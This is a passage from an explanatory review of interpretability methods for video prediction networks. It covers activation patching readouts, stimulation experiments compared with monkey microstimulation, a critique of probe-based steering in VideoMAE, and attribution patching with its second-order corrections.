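Pixel error, the obvious readout for a predicted frame, is a poor measure of where objects are. Suppose each frame is a row of black pixels with value 0, and the ball is one white pixel with value 1. The donor's forecast shows the ball at position 8, and the readout is the sum of squared pixel differences from that frame.

| Forecast after the patch | Squared pixel error | Recovery from pixel error | Recovery from position |
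|---|---|---|---|
| ball at 12 (no effect) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ball at 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ball at 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no ball | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |

Pixel error does not detect the half effect of patching v1, because a ball in the wrong place adds the same error however far away it is. It also gives a patch that deletes the ball half the full score. Tracking the ball's position gives the right score in the first three cases and makes the failure in the fourth obvious. Where there is no single object to track, as with a moving texture, one can estimate optical flow between the last real frame and the forecast. In this example, the flow would be 2 pixels to the right or to the left.

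A patching experiment needs to show more than that the frames changed. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tests video generators by changing the depicted scene instead of hidden units. In one case, moving a domino should have interrupted a cascade. The two generated videos differed, but mainly in the identity and shape of the dominoes.

A yes-or-no readout can miss a unit's partial contribution. If the readout is whether the forecast ball turns around, patching v1 alone scores 0 and patching both velocity units scores 1, so v1 appears to do nothing. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) uses a readout of this kind, the share of left-rolling balls that roll to the right after an intervention. It is easy to interpret, but Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory work because contributions that don't cross the threshold go unnoticed.

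Even with a good readout, a patching experiment needs a matched control. In a language model, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each patch on an equal number of randomly chosen components, and counts the components under study as responsible only if patching them has a larger effect than patching the random ones.

### Exchanging a red mass for a blue one

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, used minimal pairs and a tracked readout in a 30-block transformer that predicts video. The model receives 65 frames of a mass oscillating on a spring and generates the next 64. In the training videos, red masses always oscillated slowly (2.2 to 3.0 radians per second) and blue masses quickly (5.2 to 6.4), so the network could base its forecast on either the observed motion or the color.

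The main patching experiments used three networks that had received only the last eight frames of motion, preceded by a blank background. In a typical pair, the donor video showed a fast blue mass and the recipient showed the same mass in red, with identical trajectory, final position and velocity, and random seed. Wang and colleagues kept pairs for which the network predicted fast motion for the blue mass and slow motion for the red one, meaning that its prediction depended on color.

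They then replaced the recipient's activity at one depth with the donor's for all the observed frames, but not for the future frames. The network generates video by refining random noise in 20 passes, and they repeated the replacement in each pass.

A program tracked the mass in the generated frames and fitted a sine wave to its position. The frequency of that wave was used in the recovery formula. A video counted as valid only if the program found the mass in at least 90 percent of the frames, never lost it for more than three frames in a row, and never recorded a jump of more than 12 pixels. A patch succeeded if the video was valid and the recovery was between 0.75 and 1.25. The patching depth was chosen separately for each network (after block 3, 4 or 6). On video pairs not used to choose the depth, 92.4 percent of patches succeeded.

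The same replacement stopped working deeper in the network. Wang and colleagues tried it at all 31 possible depths in 15 networks. For the errors that remained at each stage of training, the replacement worked at an average of 10.9 depths early on and 9.6 at the end. In individual cases, it stopped working abruptly. In a larger pretrained generator that they adapted to the same task, median recovery fell sharply between blocks 12 and 13.

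This is probably because the future frames have already received the information by then. In attention, each position uses its query to collect information from the keys and values of other positions. When Wang and colleagues made a successful patch but restored the recipient's original keys and values for the observed frames, the recovery disappeared. Restoring the queries had little effect. Changing the activity for the observed frames after this transfer is too late, even though the network still holds that activity.

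Wang and colleagues conclude that the correct motion was already available inside the network and that the patch allowed it to control the forecast. But the design of the pair also allows a simpler explanation. The donor and recipient videos differ only in color, so any difference the patch introduces must come from color. In the early blocks, the patch may do little more than turn the red mass blue, which would lead the model to predict fast motion because blue masses were fast in the training videos. Consistent with this explanation, their edits from slow to fast also shifted the color of the generated mass towards blue.

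However, the difference between donor and recipient activity varied systematically with the mass's position and velocity, so it can't be just a color label. A test using two masses of the same ambiguous color but different observed motion would better distinguish the two explanations. The finding about depth holds under either explanation, because it is about when the observed frames stop affecting the forecast.

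Experimenters must also choose which denoising passes to intervene in, and the evidence on this choice conflicts. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) intervenes only in the first 5 of 50 passes, on the grounds that the model mainly determines motion there. Wang and colleagues found that edits in early passes alone did not change the motion in the finished video, while edits in late passes or in all of them did. The two studies used different networks and different measurements. The first measures the update that the model computes within the region of the object, while Wang and colleagues measured motion in the finished video.

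### Two natural clips

Pairs of real videos are much harder to control. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) patched activity between clips of a bowling strike and a gutter ball, using a transformer that classifies videos rather than predicting them. A probe could tell the clips apart with 100 percent accuracy from the first layer, which Chereddy attributes to superficial differences. The patching could have picked up such differences too, and Chereddy acknowledges that background texture might explain the result.

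The network labels both clips "bowling", so its output could not be used to measure the effect of a patch. Chereddy instead measured how much each patch changed the activity of the final layer, as a percentage of the original difference between the clips. Patching a single component produced a change of 38 to 60 percent. In layers 4 to 9, the change was 2 to 14 percentage points larger for the blocks that process each position separately than for attention, and Chereddy concludes that these blocks contribute most to building a signal of success or failure.

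But this score uses the length of the change and only the sign of its direction. A patch that moves the activity mostly in irrelevant directions scores as high as one that moves it the same distance straight towards the strike, as long as part of the movement is in the right direction. Measuring the change along the line between the two clips would avoid this. The percentages show that patching these components changes the final layer a good deal, but not that the components carry information about the outcome.

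### The counting study

Huang and Chang controlled their pairs much better, although their network counts objects in still images. They fine-tuned a standard 12-layer vision transformer on artificial images, 100 for each count from 1 to 10. The objects were squares that filled one patch of the grid into which the network divides an image, and rectangles that filled three, so every patch was completely full or completely empty. The network reached 100 percent accuracy in training and testing.

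They exchanged activity at the shared object, the summary patch, and the object that appears in only one of the two images. They patched one layer at a time and measured the network's score for "two" minus its score for "one".

| Place of the exchange | Layers where it changed the answer | Layers where a probe exceeded 90% |
|---|---|---|
| object that only one image contains | early | final |
| object that both images contain | middle | final |
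| summary patch | final | middle onwards |

The result for the removed object is unsurprising, because in the early layers a patch mostly represents what is in it. The result for the shared object is more surprising, because the object looks the same in both images, yet its activity in the middle layers contains information about the rest of the scene. In a video network, too, activity at the ball's location may represent something other than the ball.

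With larger counts, patching moved the answer towards the donor's count but did not reliably reproduce it, so this information is imprecise. With three objects in the donor and only the rectangle in the recipient, patching the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), but never to 3. With four objects in the donor, patching the rectangle and one square raised the answer from 1 to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but patching a second square as well never raised it to 4.

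The mismatch between probes and patching is more convincing in the final layers than in the middle ones. A probe had to distinguish ten counts after training on about 750 images, with 768 numbers to read from each image patch, whereas patching only had to change the answer from one to two. A probe with an easier task might have done better in the middle layers. A weak probe can't explain the mismatch in the final layers, where the probes were accurate.

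### States that no real video would produce

Every real clip gives the toy network v1 = v2 = c. Patching v1 alone gives v1 = −2 and v2 = 2, a state no real clip produces. The network then forecasts 10, which means the ball stops dead, and this happens in neither clip. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this problem is general. Exchanging individual units is guaranteed to produce a natural state only if every combination of naturally occurring values is itself natural. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius r around zero. Taking the first unit's value from (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from its center.

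Not all impossible states are harmful. Patching v1 and v2 but not c produces one, with velocities of −2 and c = 2, but nothing reads c, so the forecast is exactly the donor's. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the claim is about. They consider it harmful in two situations.

One is when the patch activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that has no influence on real inputs. In one of their examples, a network outputs

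y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

and h1 always equals h2 on real inputs, so the two cancel. The recipient's state is (1, 1, 1, 1), giving y = 1, and the donor's is (3, 3, −1, −1), giving y = −1. Patching only h2 gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The recovery score is a perfect 1, for a unit whose contribution always cancels in normal operation. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in practice, but the example shows that even full recovery doesn't prove that the network normally works this way.

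The other harmful case is a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the tested situations but alters the output in others. In the paper's example, a patched network gives the intended answer while a separate context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it switches to a third answer, which the unpatched network would never give in that range. A patch in a video network might produce the right forecast for a ball in the open but fail when a wall is nearby, so it needs testing in a range of scenes.

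Their remedy applies when the experimenter learns which directions in the hidden state to exchange, instead of choosing units in advance. For each patch, they average real states that have the values the patched state is supposed to have. They then train the directions so that patched states are close to this average. In a small artificial network, this reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while the patches remained over 99 percent accurate. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding this objective with a small weight also brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

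Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. They tested the version that targets only the causal directions in simple artificial settings and nowhere else. The method also has nothing to adjust when the units are fixed in advance. For that case, they suggest an approximate test of whether a patched state's deviation from natural states is harmless. The experimenter computes how the patched state differs from the nearest natural states of the intended kind, then adds that difference to other natural states. If the output stays the same, the deviation is probably harmless.

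Suppose the intended state in the toy network is a ball at position 10 moving left at speed 2, so v1, v2 and c should all be −2. Patching v1 and v2 leaves only c wrong, at 4 too high. Adding 4 to c never changes a forecast, so this patch passes the test. Patching v1 alone leaves both v2 and c 4 too high. Adding 4 to both in any other state raises its one-step forecast by 2, so this patch fails.

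## Stimulation: adding activity to chosen units

In a stimulation experiment, the researcher adds a chosen amount to a unit's activity while the network runs, whereas patching can only give a unit activity that it had on some other video. If adding activity to some units moves the forecast to the right and subtracting it moves the forecast to the left, the network uses those units, and the direction of the shift is a clue to what they encode. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers stimulate neurons with a weak electric current.

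### Shifting a monkey's judgement of motion

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment on the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey brain, where more than 90 percent of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neurons that prefer the same direction are grouped in columns, so a weak current from a fine electrode activates mostly neurons with the same preference.

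Each monkey watched a field of dots for a second or two. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, while the rest appeared at random places. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions it had seen, and received a drink if it was right. The fewer dots moved together, the harder the task was.

Before each experiment, Newsome and colleagues recorded from the site to find its preferred direction and the part of the visual field it responded to. They showed the dots there, moving in either the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they applied 10-microampere pulses for as long as the dots were visible. Earlier measurements suggested that this current directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip.

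The effect of stimulation was expressed as the percentage of extra dots moving in the preferred direction that would have changed the monkey's choices by the same amount. It was 7.7 percent at one example site and 20.1 percent at another. Stimulation significantly shifted choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, when chance alone would produce about three such sites. At 29 of the 30, the monkey chose the preferred direction more often.

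Stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart, with opposite preferred directions, shifted the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank greatly or disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the site responded to. The current therefore probably did not simply push the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights, because the position of the dots should then have made no difference.

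The monkeys reported motion they had just seen, so their choice is a present readout. Nobody asked them where the dots would go next.

### Why a directed shift says more than a deficit

The same laboratory had already damaged MT with injections of a neurotoxin. The next day, the monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction. Their judgements were normal on the other side of the visual field, and so was their ability to tell the orientation of a faint stationary grating. These controls showed that the deficit was specific, but Newsome and colleagues point out that it doesn't show what MT contributes. In the extreme case, MT might only supply a constant background drive to another area that detects direction.

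Stimulation makes that explanation much less plausible. Extra background drive should not consistently favour one direction, let alone opposite directions at sites a quarter of a millimetre apart.

The toy network shows the same difference. Setting v1 to 0 shifts the forecast in opposite directions for balls moving right and left, and has no effect for a ball at rest, because v1 is already 0. Adding 1 to v1 raises the forecast by 0.5 in all three cases. For example, the forecast rises from 12 to 12.5 for the usual clip, and from 10 to 10.5 for a ball at rest at position 10. This consistent shift to the right suggests that v1 carries a signed quantity, which a rise in error could not show.

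Adding 1 to v1 and subtracting 1 from it both raise the squared error from 0 to 0.25, so an experimenter has to measure the ball's signed position to tell the two apart.

Stimulating neurons that respond selectively to a quantity doesn't always shift judgements of it. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews several cases. In one, stimulating MT sites that respond to depth biased monkeys' judgements when they compared a surface in visual noise with the point they were looking at, but not when they compared a patch with its immediate surroundings. Yet some of the MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance on the second task. In network terms, the information was decodable, but there was no sign that the second judgement depended on it.

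Monkeys can also learn to respond to the stimulation itself. Cicmil and Krug report that, after extensive training, monkeys can detect small currents in every visual area tested. Newsome and colleagues guarded against such learning by rewarding only correct reports of the dots. A network can't learn this way if its weights stay fixed during the test.

### Units, neighbourhoods and directions

In a network, stimulation replaces the hidden state h with

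h′ = h + α·d

where d is a list of numbers, one per unit, that specifies where the activity goes, and α is the dose. There are three common choices for d:

- To stimulate one unit, d is 1 for that unit and 0 for the others.
- To stimulate a neighbourhood, d is largest at a central unit and falls off with distance, much like the effect of a current in the brain. This requires units that have positions and resemble their neighbours.
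- To stimulate along a direction in the hidden state, d gives every unit its own weight, positive or negative. The weights often come from a probe.

The table shows four stimulations of the toy network, for the ball that moves from 8 to 10.

| Addition | Present readout | Forecast, 1 step | Forecast, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 to v1 | 10 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 to v1 and 1 to v2 | 10 | 13 | 19 |
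| 1 to p | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| 1 to c | 10 | 12 | 16 |

Newsome and colleagues' unit of measurement is useful here too. Adding 1 to v1 makes the network forecast what it would normally forecast for a ball at 10 with speed 2.5. This holds at both horizons, so the addition is equivalent to increasing the speed by 0.5. Adding 1 to p produces the first-horizon forecast for a ball at 10 with speed 3, but the second-horizon forecast for one with speed 2.33. No single change of speed reproduces both forecasts, which is evidence that p doesn't encode speed.

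### Dose and response

In the toy network, the shift is proportional to the dose. Adding α to v1 moves the one-step forecast by α/2, and a negative dose moves it the other way. Real networks are not linear, so one has to measure the response at several positive and negative doses.

Stronger stimulation can be less effective. According to Cicmil and Krug, when the MT experimenters raised the current from 10 to 80 microamperes, the bias towards the preferred direction disappeared and the monkeys' performance got worse. The stronger current had probably added noise and spread to neurons with other preferences. An experimenter who tried only 80 microamperes would have seen the worse performance but missed the bias.

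In a network, the addition reaches exactly the units the experimenter chose, but a large dose can still produce an off-distribution state. It can also saturate the response. Suppose the toy network never forecasts a movement of more than 4 per step. Doses of 5, 10, 15 and 20 to v1 then all give a forecast of 14, and the experimenter learns nothing about the effect of doses between 0 and 5. A good starting dose is a fraction of the unit's normal variation across videos.

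### Random additions of equal size

Adding activity almost anywhere in a network may change its output, so the usual control is to add a random vector of the same size (the square root of the sum of the squared additions). Random vectors point one way as often as the opposite way, so in a linear network their effects average to zero. The right comparison for the effect of the chosen addition is therefore the spread of the random effects, not their average.

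The last column gives the exact spread for the toy network, measured as the root-mean-square effect of adding a random vector of size 1 to the four units.

| Readout | Effect of adding 1 to v1 | Typical random effect |
|---|---|---|
| present readout | 0 | 0.50 |
| forecast, 1 step | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| forecast, 3 steps | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| forecast, 1 step, minus present readout | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Adding v1 changes the one-step forecast no more than adding a random vector does, because most random vectors also change p, which strongly affects the forecast. Unlike them, v1 changes the forecast without changing the present readout. The random control therefore works better with a readout that isolates the quantity being tested, in this case the network's predicted movement.

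Random additions are a much easier control to beat in a large network. A random vector is spread over all the units, so its typical effect on a linear readout is the largest possible effect for a vector of that size divided by the square root of the number of units. VideoMAE represents each patch with 768 numbers, so the typical effect is about 1/28 of the largest. Almost any direction with some connection to the readout will have a larger effect than that. More demanding controls would be the difference in activity between two randomly chosen videos, rescaled to equal size, or the weights of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

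### Raising biases in a digit classifier

Stimulation of artificial vision networks predates the recent work on video. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) tested a small convolutional network, which classified handwritten digits with 99.2 percent accuracy, on digits mixed with varying amounts of noise. As the share of signal increased, its accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve like those from experiments with humans and monkeys.

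They then raised the biases in one layer at a time. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input for every image, so raising it has the same effect as a steady current. In the final, fully connected layer, higher biases shifted the curve to the left for every digit, so the network answered with the target digit at noise levels where it previously had not. Lowering the biases had the opposite effect.

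The effects were inconsistent in the earlier, convolutional layers. Raising biases in the second convolutional layer helped the network recognize the digit 3 but made it worse at recognizing 0 and 1. Changing biases in the first layer almost always made recognition worse. Borji and Lin suspect this is because all digits share the features that layer detects.

The consistent result in the last layer is less surprising, since that layer feeds straight into the choice of digit. The difficulty in the other layers is that a unit in an early layer may contribute to many outputs at once, and adding to it then doesn't favour any particular one. Comparisons between the layers are rough, because Borji and Lin made each increase proportional to the units' activity and scaled it by a different factor in each layer.

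### Simulated microstimulation and real monkeys

In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used simulated stimulation to predict the results of real stimulation in the inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area whose neurons respond to complex objects such as faces.

In most image networks, a unit's neighbours need not have anything in common with it. Mehrer and colleagues therefore placed the units of each layer on a two-dimensional sheet and added a term to the training objective:

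SL = 1 − Corr(r, D)

For pairs of units, r is the similarity of their responses and D is 1/(distance + 1). Training reduces SL, so units that are close together come to respond alike, as they do in the cortex. They then modelled the effect of an electrode on a unit at distance d as

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γ·f, r_max) · exp(−d/λ(I))

The first factor sets how strongly the units respond. It rises with the pulse rate f, from a baseline of 30 spikes per second to a ceiling of 200. The second factor makes the effect fall off with distance from the electrode. At distance λ, the effect is 37 percent of its value at the electrode, and at 2λ it is 14 percent. The distance λ grows with the current I, so a larger current spreads the effect further.

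To match the simulated sheet to a monkey's brain, Mehrer and colleagues showed both the same images and looked for the position of a virtual electrode grid that best agreed with the real one. For each site, they generated sequences of seven images designed to change its activity step by step. The monkey saw an image from a sequence and had to choose which of the sequence's two end images it matched. The model's choice depended on which end image produced more similar activity in a late layer. They picked the combinations of site and sequence with the largest predicted effects and tested them in two monkeys, mixing trials with and without current.

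In the first experiment, the predicted shifts in choice correlated with the measured shifts across sites and sequences (r = 0.53, or 0.58 and 0.53 for the two monkeys separately). The model therefore predicted, with some success, which combinations of site and sequence would have larger effects, although its predictions accounted for only about 28 percent of the variance. But overall, the monkeys' choices did not shift significantly in the intended direction.

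The second experiment allowed candidate sites to be closer together, and only one monkey could take part because the signals from the other's implant had deteriorated. This time the choices shifted significantly (p = 0.043), but the correlation with the predictions was close to zero (r = 0.09, p = 0.8). Neither experiment showed both a reliable shift and a reliable prediction of its size. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test randomly chosen sites and sequences as a baseline, so some of the shift in the second experiment might have occurred without the model's guidance.

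They also trained a linear map from the network's deepest layer to an image generator, to see what simulated stimulation would look like. Stimulating a site that responds to faces turned a cat's tail into a second face in one image, and enlarged a bear's face in another. Stimulating sites with little preference for faces did not reliably have this effect. But they fitted the map to activity without stimulation, so it is hard to know how well the map works on stimulated states.

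Mehrer and colleagues trained their network on still images, and Borji and Lin trained theirs to recognise digits, so neither study concerns a network that predicts video. Still, one clear strength of the correlation with the monkeys' choices is that the outcome came from outside the network and could have contradicted the prediction.

### Steering VideoMAE

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, applied stimulation to VideoMAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. Joseph and colleagues had found that probes could best tell physically possible videos from impossible ones in VideoMAE's middle layers. Alam wanted to know whether stimulation could also control this signal.

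The videos came from IntPhys, a set of computer-generated scenes in matched pairs, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible version, an object might disappear behind a screen and reappear somewhere else, or pass through another object. Alam used 216 videos to train probes, 72 to validate them and 72 to test the steering. Each probe received a layer's activity averaged over all patches and estimated the probability that the video was impossible.

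Among the probes at layers 0 to 11, the one at layer 5 was the most accurate, at 70.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe at layer 0 reached 69.8 percent, so the probe results alone give little reason to single out layer 5.

Alam then scaled the probe's weights w to length 1 (v = w/‖w‖) and added α·v to the activity of every patch. Without steering, the average estimated probability of "impossible" on the test videos was 0.595. It rose to 1.0 with α = 5 and fell to about 0 with α = −5. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is "not only readable, but also directly steerable".

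### A probe scored on its own weights

The result looks like a strong directed shift, with the right sign at both doses. But the readout was the layer-5 probe, and the added vector consisted of that probe's own weights. The probe's estimate is

P(impossible) = σ(w·f + b)

where f is the average activity at layer 5, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Adding α·v to every patch adds α·v to f. Since w·v = ‖w‖, the number inside the brackets rises by exactly α‖w‖, on every video.

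Any probe of this form, in any network, would respond in the same way to its own weights, even if it were trained on random labels. The calculation leaves out everything VideoMAE does after layer 5, so the result can't show that the network uses the signal. Steering the probe on unit c in the toy network gave the same false success.

Saturation also explains the share of videos whose classification changed. Without steering, the probe classified about 75 percent of the test videos as impossible, although only half of them were. With enough positive steering, it classifies all of them as impossible, so the other 25 percent change. With enough negative steering, it classifies all of them as possible, so the 75 percent change. Alam reports these same two figures at every dose from 5 to 20. Because even the smallest dose saturated the response, the experiment doesn't show how the effect depends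 on the dose.

Alam didn't inject any random vectors, but doing so would not have helped much here. Among vectors of a given size, a linear probe's own weights change its output the most, so adding them would have changed the output more than adding random vectors, even if they had no effect on the network's computation.

The study does use a random vector, measuring its angle to the probe's weights as 85 degrees. Alam takes this as a sign that the weights have a meaningful structure. However, the angle to a randomly oriented vector has the same distribution whatever the other vector is, so it can't reveal structure. Alam also found an angle of 90 degrees between the weights and a direction for left and right motion, but two unrelated vectors of 768 numbers are typically within about two degrees of a right angle.

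### Injections after the readout

Alam also injected the layer-5 vector at each layer separately, with α at 10, to find where steering works.

| Injection layer | Share of classifications changed, at the layer-5 probe | Similarity of the change at layer 5 to the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
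| 6 to 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

VideoMAE computes its layers in order, so an addition at layer 6 or later can't affect the probe at layer 5. The drop to zero after layer 5 therefore doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the physics signal is localised in layer 5 and the layers before it. In the toy network, adding 1 to the forecast itself changes it from 12 to 13 but leaves v1 at 2, so an unchanged v1 doesn't show that an addition has no effect on the forecast.

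The rows for layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because there the network had to carry the addition forward. The similarity is a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Even from layer 0, a substantial part of the vector reached layer 5. This is partly because each transformer block adds its result to the activity it receives, so an injected vector continues forward unless later blocks cancel it. The share of changed classifications isn't useful for ranking these layers, because positive steering could raise it to at most 0.25. Random vectors would be a useful control. If they moved the layer-5 probe as much from layer 0 as Alam's vector did, the effect would not be specific to Alam's vector.

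### A readout that would settle the question

One could measure the effect of every injection at the end of the encoder, using a new probe. All the injection layers would then come before the readout or coincide with it, so a zero at layer 8 could be informative. This would not fully remove the circularity, because the added vector may reach the last layer largely intact, and a second probe for the same labels could well have similar weights.

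A better readout is something the network itself produces, such as the pixels that VideoMAE's decoder fills in. Alam didn't use the decoder, and leaves decoding the steered activity into video for future work. An experiment with the decoder could run as follows:

1. Take videos in which an object passes behind a screen, and hide the blocks where it should reappear. Keep the videos for which the network fills in the object correctly without stimulation.
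2. Train the probe again on these partly hidden videos, because the encoder now receives only the visible blocks.
3. Add the probe's weights at one layer at a time, with both signs and with doses well below 5.
4. Track the object in the pixels that the decoder fills in.
5. Repeat this with random vectors of equal size and with the weights of probes trained on shuffled labels.

If VideoMAE uses the direction as a signal of physical plausibility, positive doses should make the object vanish or reappear in the wrong place more often than the control vectors do, while the rest of the picture stays intact. If positive and negative doses both just blur the picture, general damage is the more likely explanation. If moderate doses change nothing, the decoder probably doesn't depend on what the probe found. Since the decoder comes after all twelve layers, the experiment could also compare injections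 at layers 0 to 5 with those at layers 6 to 11.

This readout would still not be a strict forecast, because VideoMAE also receives later frames. Joseph and colleagues steered motion direction in V-JEPA 2, but they measured the result with a probe, which doesn't provide a forecast either. None of the three network studies described here measured the effect of stimulation on a predicted future frame.

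PredNet would allow a close copy of the MT experiment. One could show it moving dots, find the units in its representation modules that respond most to rightward motion, and add activity to them while varying the percentage of dots that move together. One would then measure the direction and speed of the dots' movement between the last real frame and the predicted one. As with the monkeys, one could express the shift as the increase in the percentage of dots moving right that would have had the same effect.

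## Finding the responsible units among thousands

Ablation, patching and stimulation all require choosing units, and a video prediction network has many. Module E2 of PredNet alone has 245,760. Patching each one separately on 100 pairs of videos takes about 25 million runs. At 100 runs per second, that is almost three days, and repeating it for each of ten time steps takes four weeks. Testing every pair of units on a single pair of videos takes 30 billion runs, or nearly ten years. The search is even larger in large language models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model processing a text of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

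Researchers therefore screen all units with a measure that takes little compute. They then test only the highest-ranking units exactly, a step that Kramár and colleagues call verification. The important property of a screen is how many responsible units it misses, because those units are never tested, while a useless unit that passes the screen only adds one test.

One can also start with large groups of units and subdivide only the groups that have an effect. This saves many runs, but if one unit in a group raises the forecast by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the group has no net effect and the search misses both units.

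### Tuning and probe weights

Ye and colleagues screened PredNet's units by tuning to find those with border-ownership selectivity. In the toy network, a screen for velocity tuning selects v1, v2 and c, and verification then rules out c because the forecast doesn't use it. Screening by probe weight selects the same three units. The probe with the smallest weights that still decodes velocity perfectly is (v1 + v2 + c)/3, so c ranks as high as the two units the forecast uses.

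Searching by tuning can also miss responsible units. In the earlier variant where the network adds a large random number to v1 and subtracts it from v2, neither unit follows the velocity, but every forecast depends on both. The probe would still find them, because the random numbers cancel in its sum. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses toy examples and artificial networks to make the general point that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution, because the contribution also depends on what later stages do with that activity.

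### Attribution patching

A gradient takes those later stages into account. Let a be a unit's activity on the recipient video, a′ its activity on the donor, and F the readout as a function of this one unit. An exact patch measures F(a′) − F(a). Attribution patching replaces the curve F with its tangent at a:

F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a unit by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two inputs by the gradient of the readout with respect to that activity. Nanda introduced the method for language models in *Attribution Patching*. It takes one forward pass on each input to collect the activities and one backward pass from the recipient's readout to get the gradients for all units at once. Nanda estimates that, for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a text of 100 tokens, this takes 30,000 times less compute than exact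 patching.

For the toy clips from the patching experiment, where the recipient ball moves from 8 to 10 and the donor ball from 12 to 10, the estimates for the one-step forecast are exact:

| Unit | Donor minus recipient | Gradient | Estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v1 | −4 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| v2 | −4 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| c | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same formula can screen units for ablation, if a′ is set to the replacement value, and for stimulation, if the difference is set to the dose. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy apply it to connections between components.

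The readout must have a gradient, which rules out many programs that track an object in the predicted frames. For a bright ball on a dark background, the average pixel position, weighted by brightness, could replace the tracker at this stage. The tracker can then score the exact patches during verification.

### Where the tangent misleads

The toy estimates are exact because the forecast is a straight-line function of each unit. They can be wrong if the network again limits its forecast movement to 4 per step. Suppose the recipient ball moves at speed 6 and the donor ball stands still, both ending at 10. The recipient's forecast is 14, and a small change to v1 doesn't affect it, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. But an exact patch sets v1 to 0, which lowers the average velocity to 3 and the forecast to 13.

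Kramár and colleagues found this kind of false negative in language models, mostly in the queries and keys of attention. When nearly all the attention is already on one position, small changes hardly affect it, but a full patch can redirect it. Their correction calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows.

The other class of false negatives that Kramár and colleagues describe comes from cancellation. Suppose a unit raises the readout by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the method overstates the second effect by 10 percent, at 9.9, the estimated total is only 0.1. To break up such cancellations, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

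According to Nanda, the approximation is decent for small patches, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for large ones, such as the whole activity at one layer and position.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the difference in activity and H the matrix of second derivatives of the readout, then

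F(a + δ) − F(a) ≈ δ·∇F + ½ δᵀHδ

Suppose a toy forecast is p + v1²/2, and a patch raises v1 from 2 to 4. The exact effect is 8 − 2 = 6. The gradient at v1 = 2 is 2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 1, so the second-order correction adds ½ × 1 × 2² = 2, which brings the estimate to the exact value of 6.

In a real network, H describes how everything after the patched component responds. Zhang and Wang report that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone made them worse.

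The correction was tested on 14 combinations of language model and task. The measure was the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Another version divides the patch into five small steps and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing between two names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
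| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing between two names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

A single correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations, and the median reduction across all 14 was about a quarter. Zhang and Wang cite reductions of 72 to 90 percent for attention heads, but only one of the 14 combinations had a reduction that large. In Pythia-410M, the patch was too big for the expansion, so the correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

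The correction can't improve the estimate for the clipped toy forecast, because the second derivative on the flat stretch is also 0. Dividing the patch into five steps moves the estimate from 0 to −0.6, closer to the exact effect of −1, because the last step starts below the limit.

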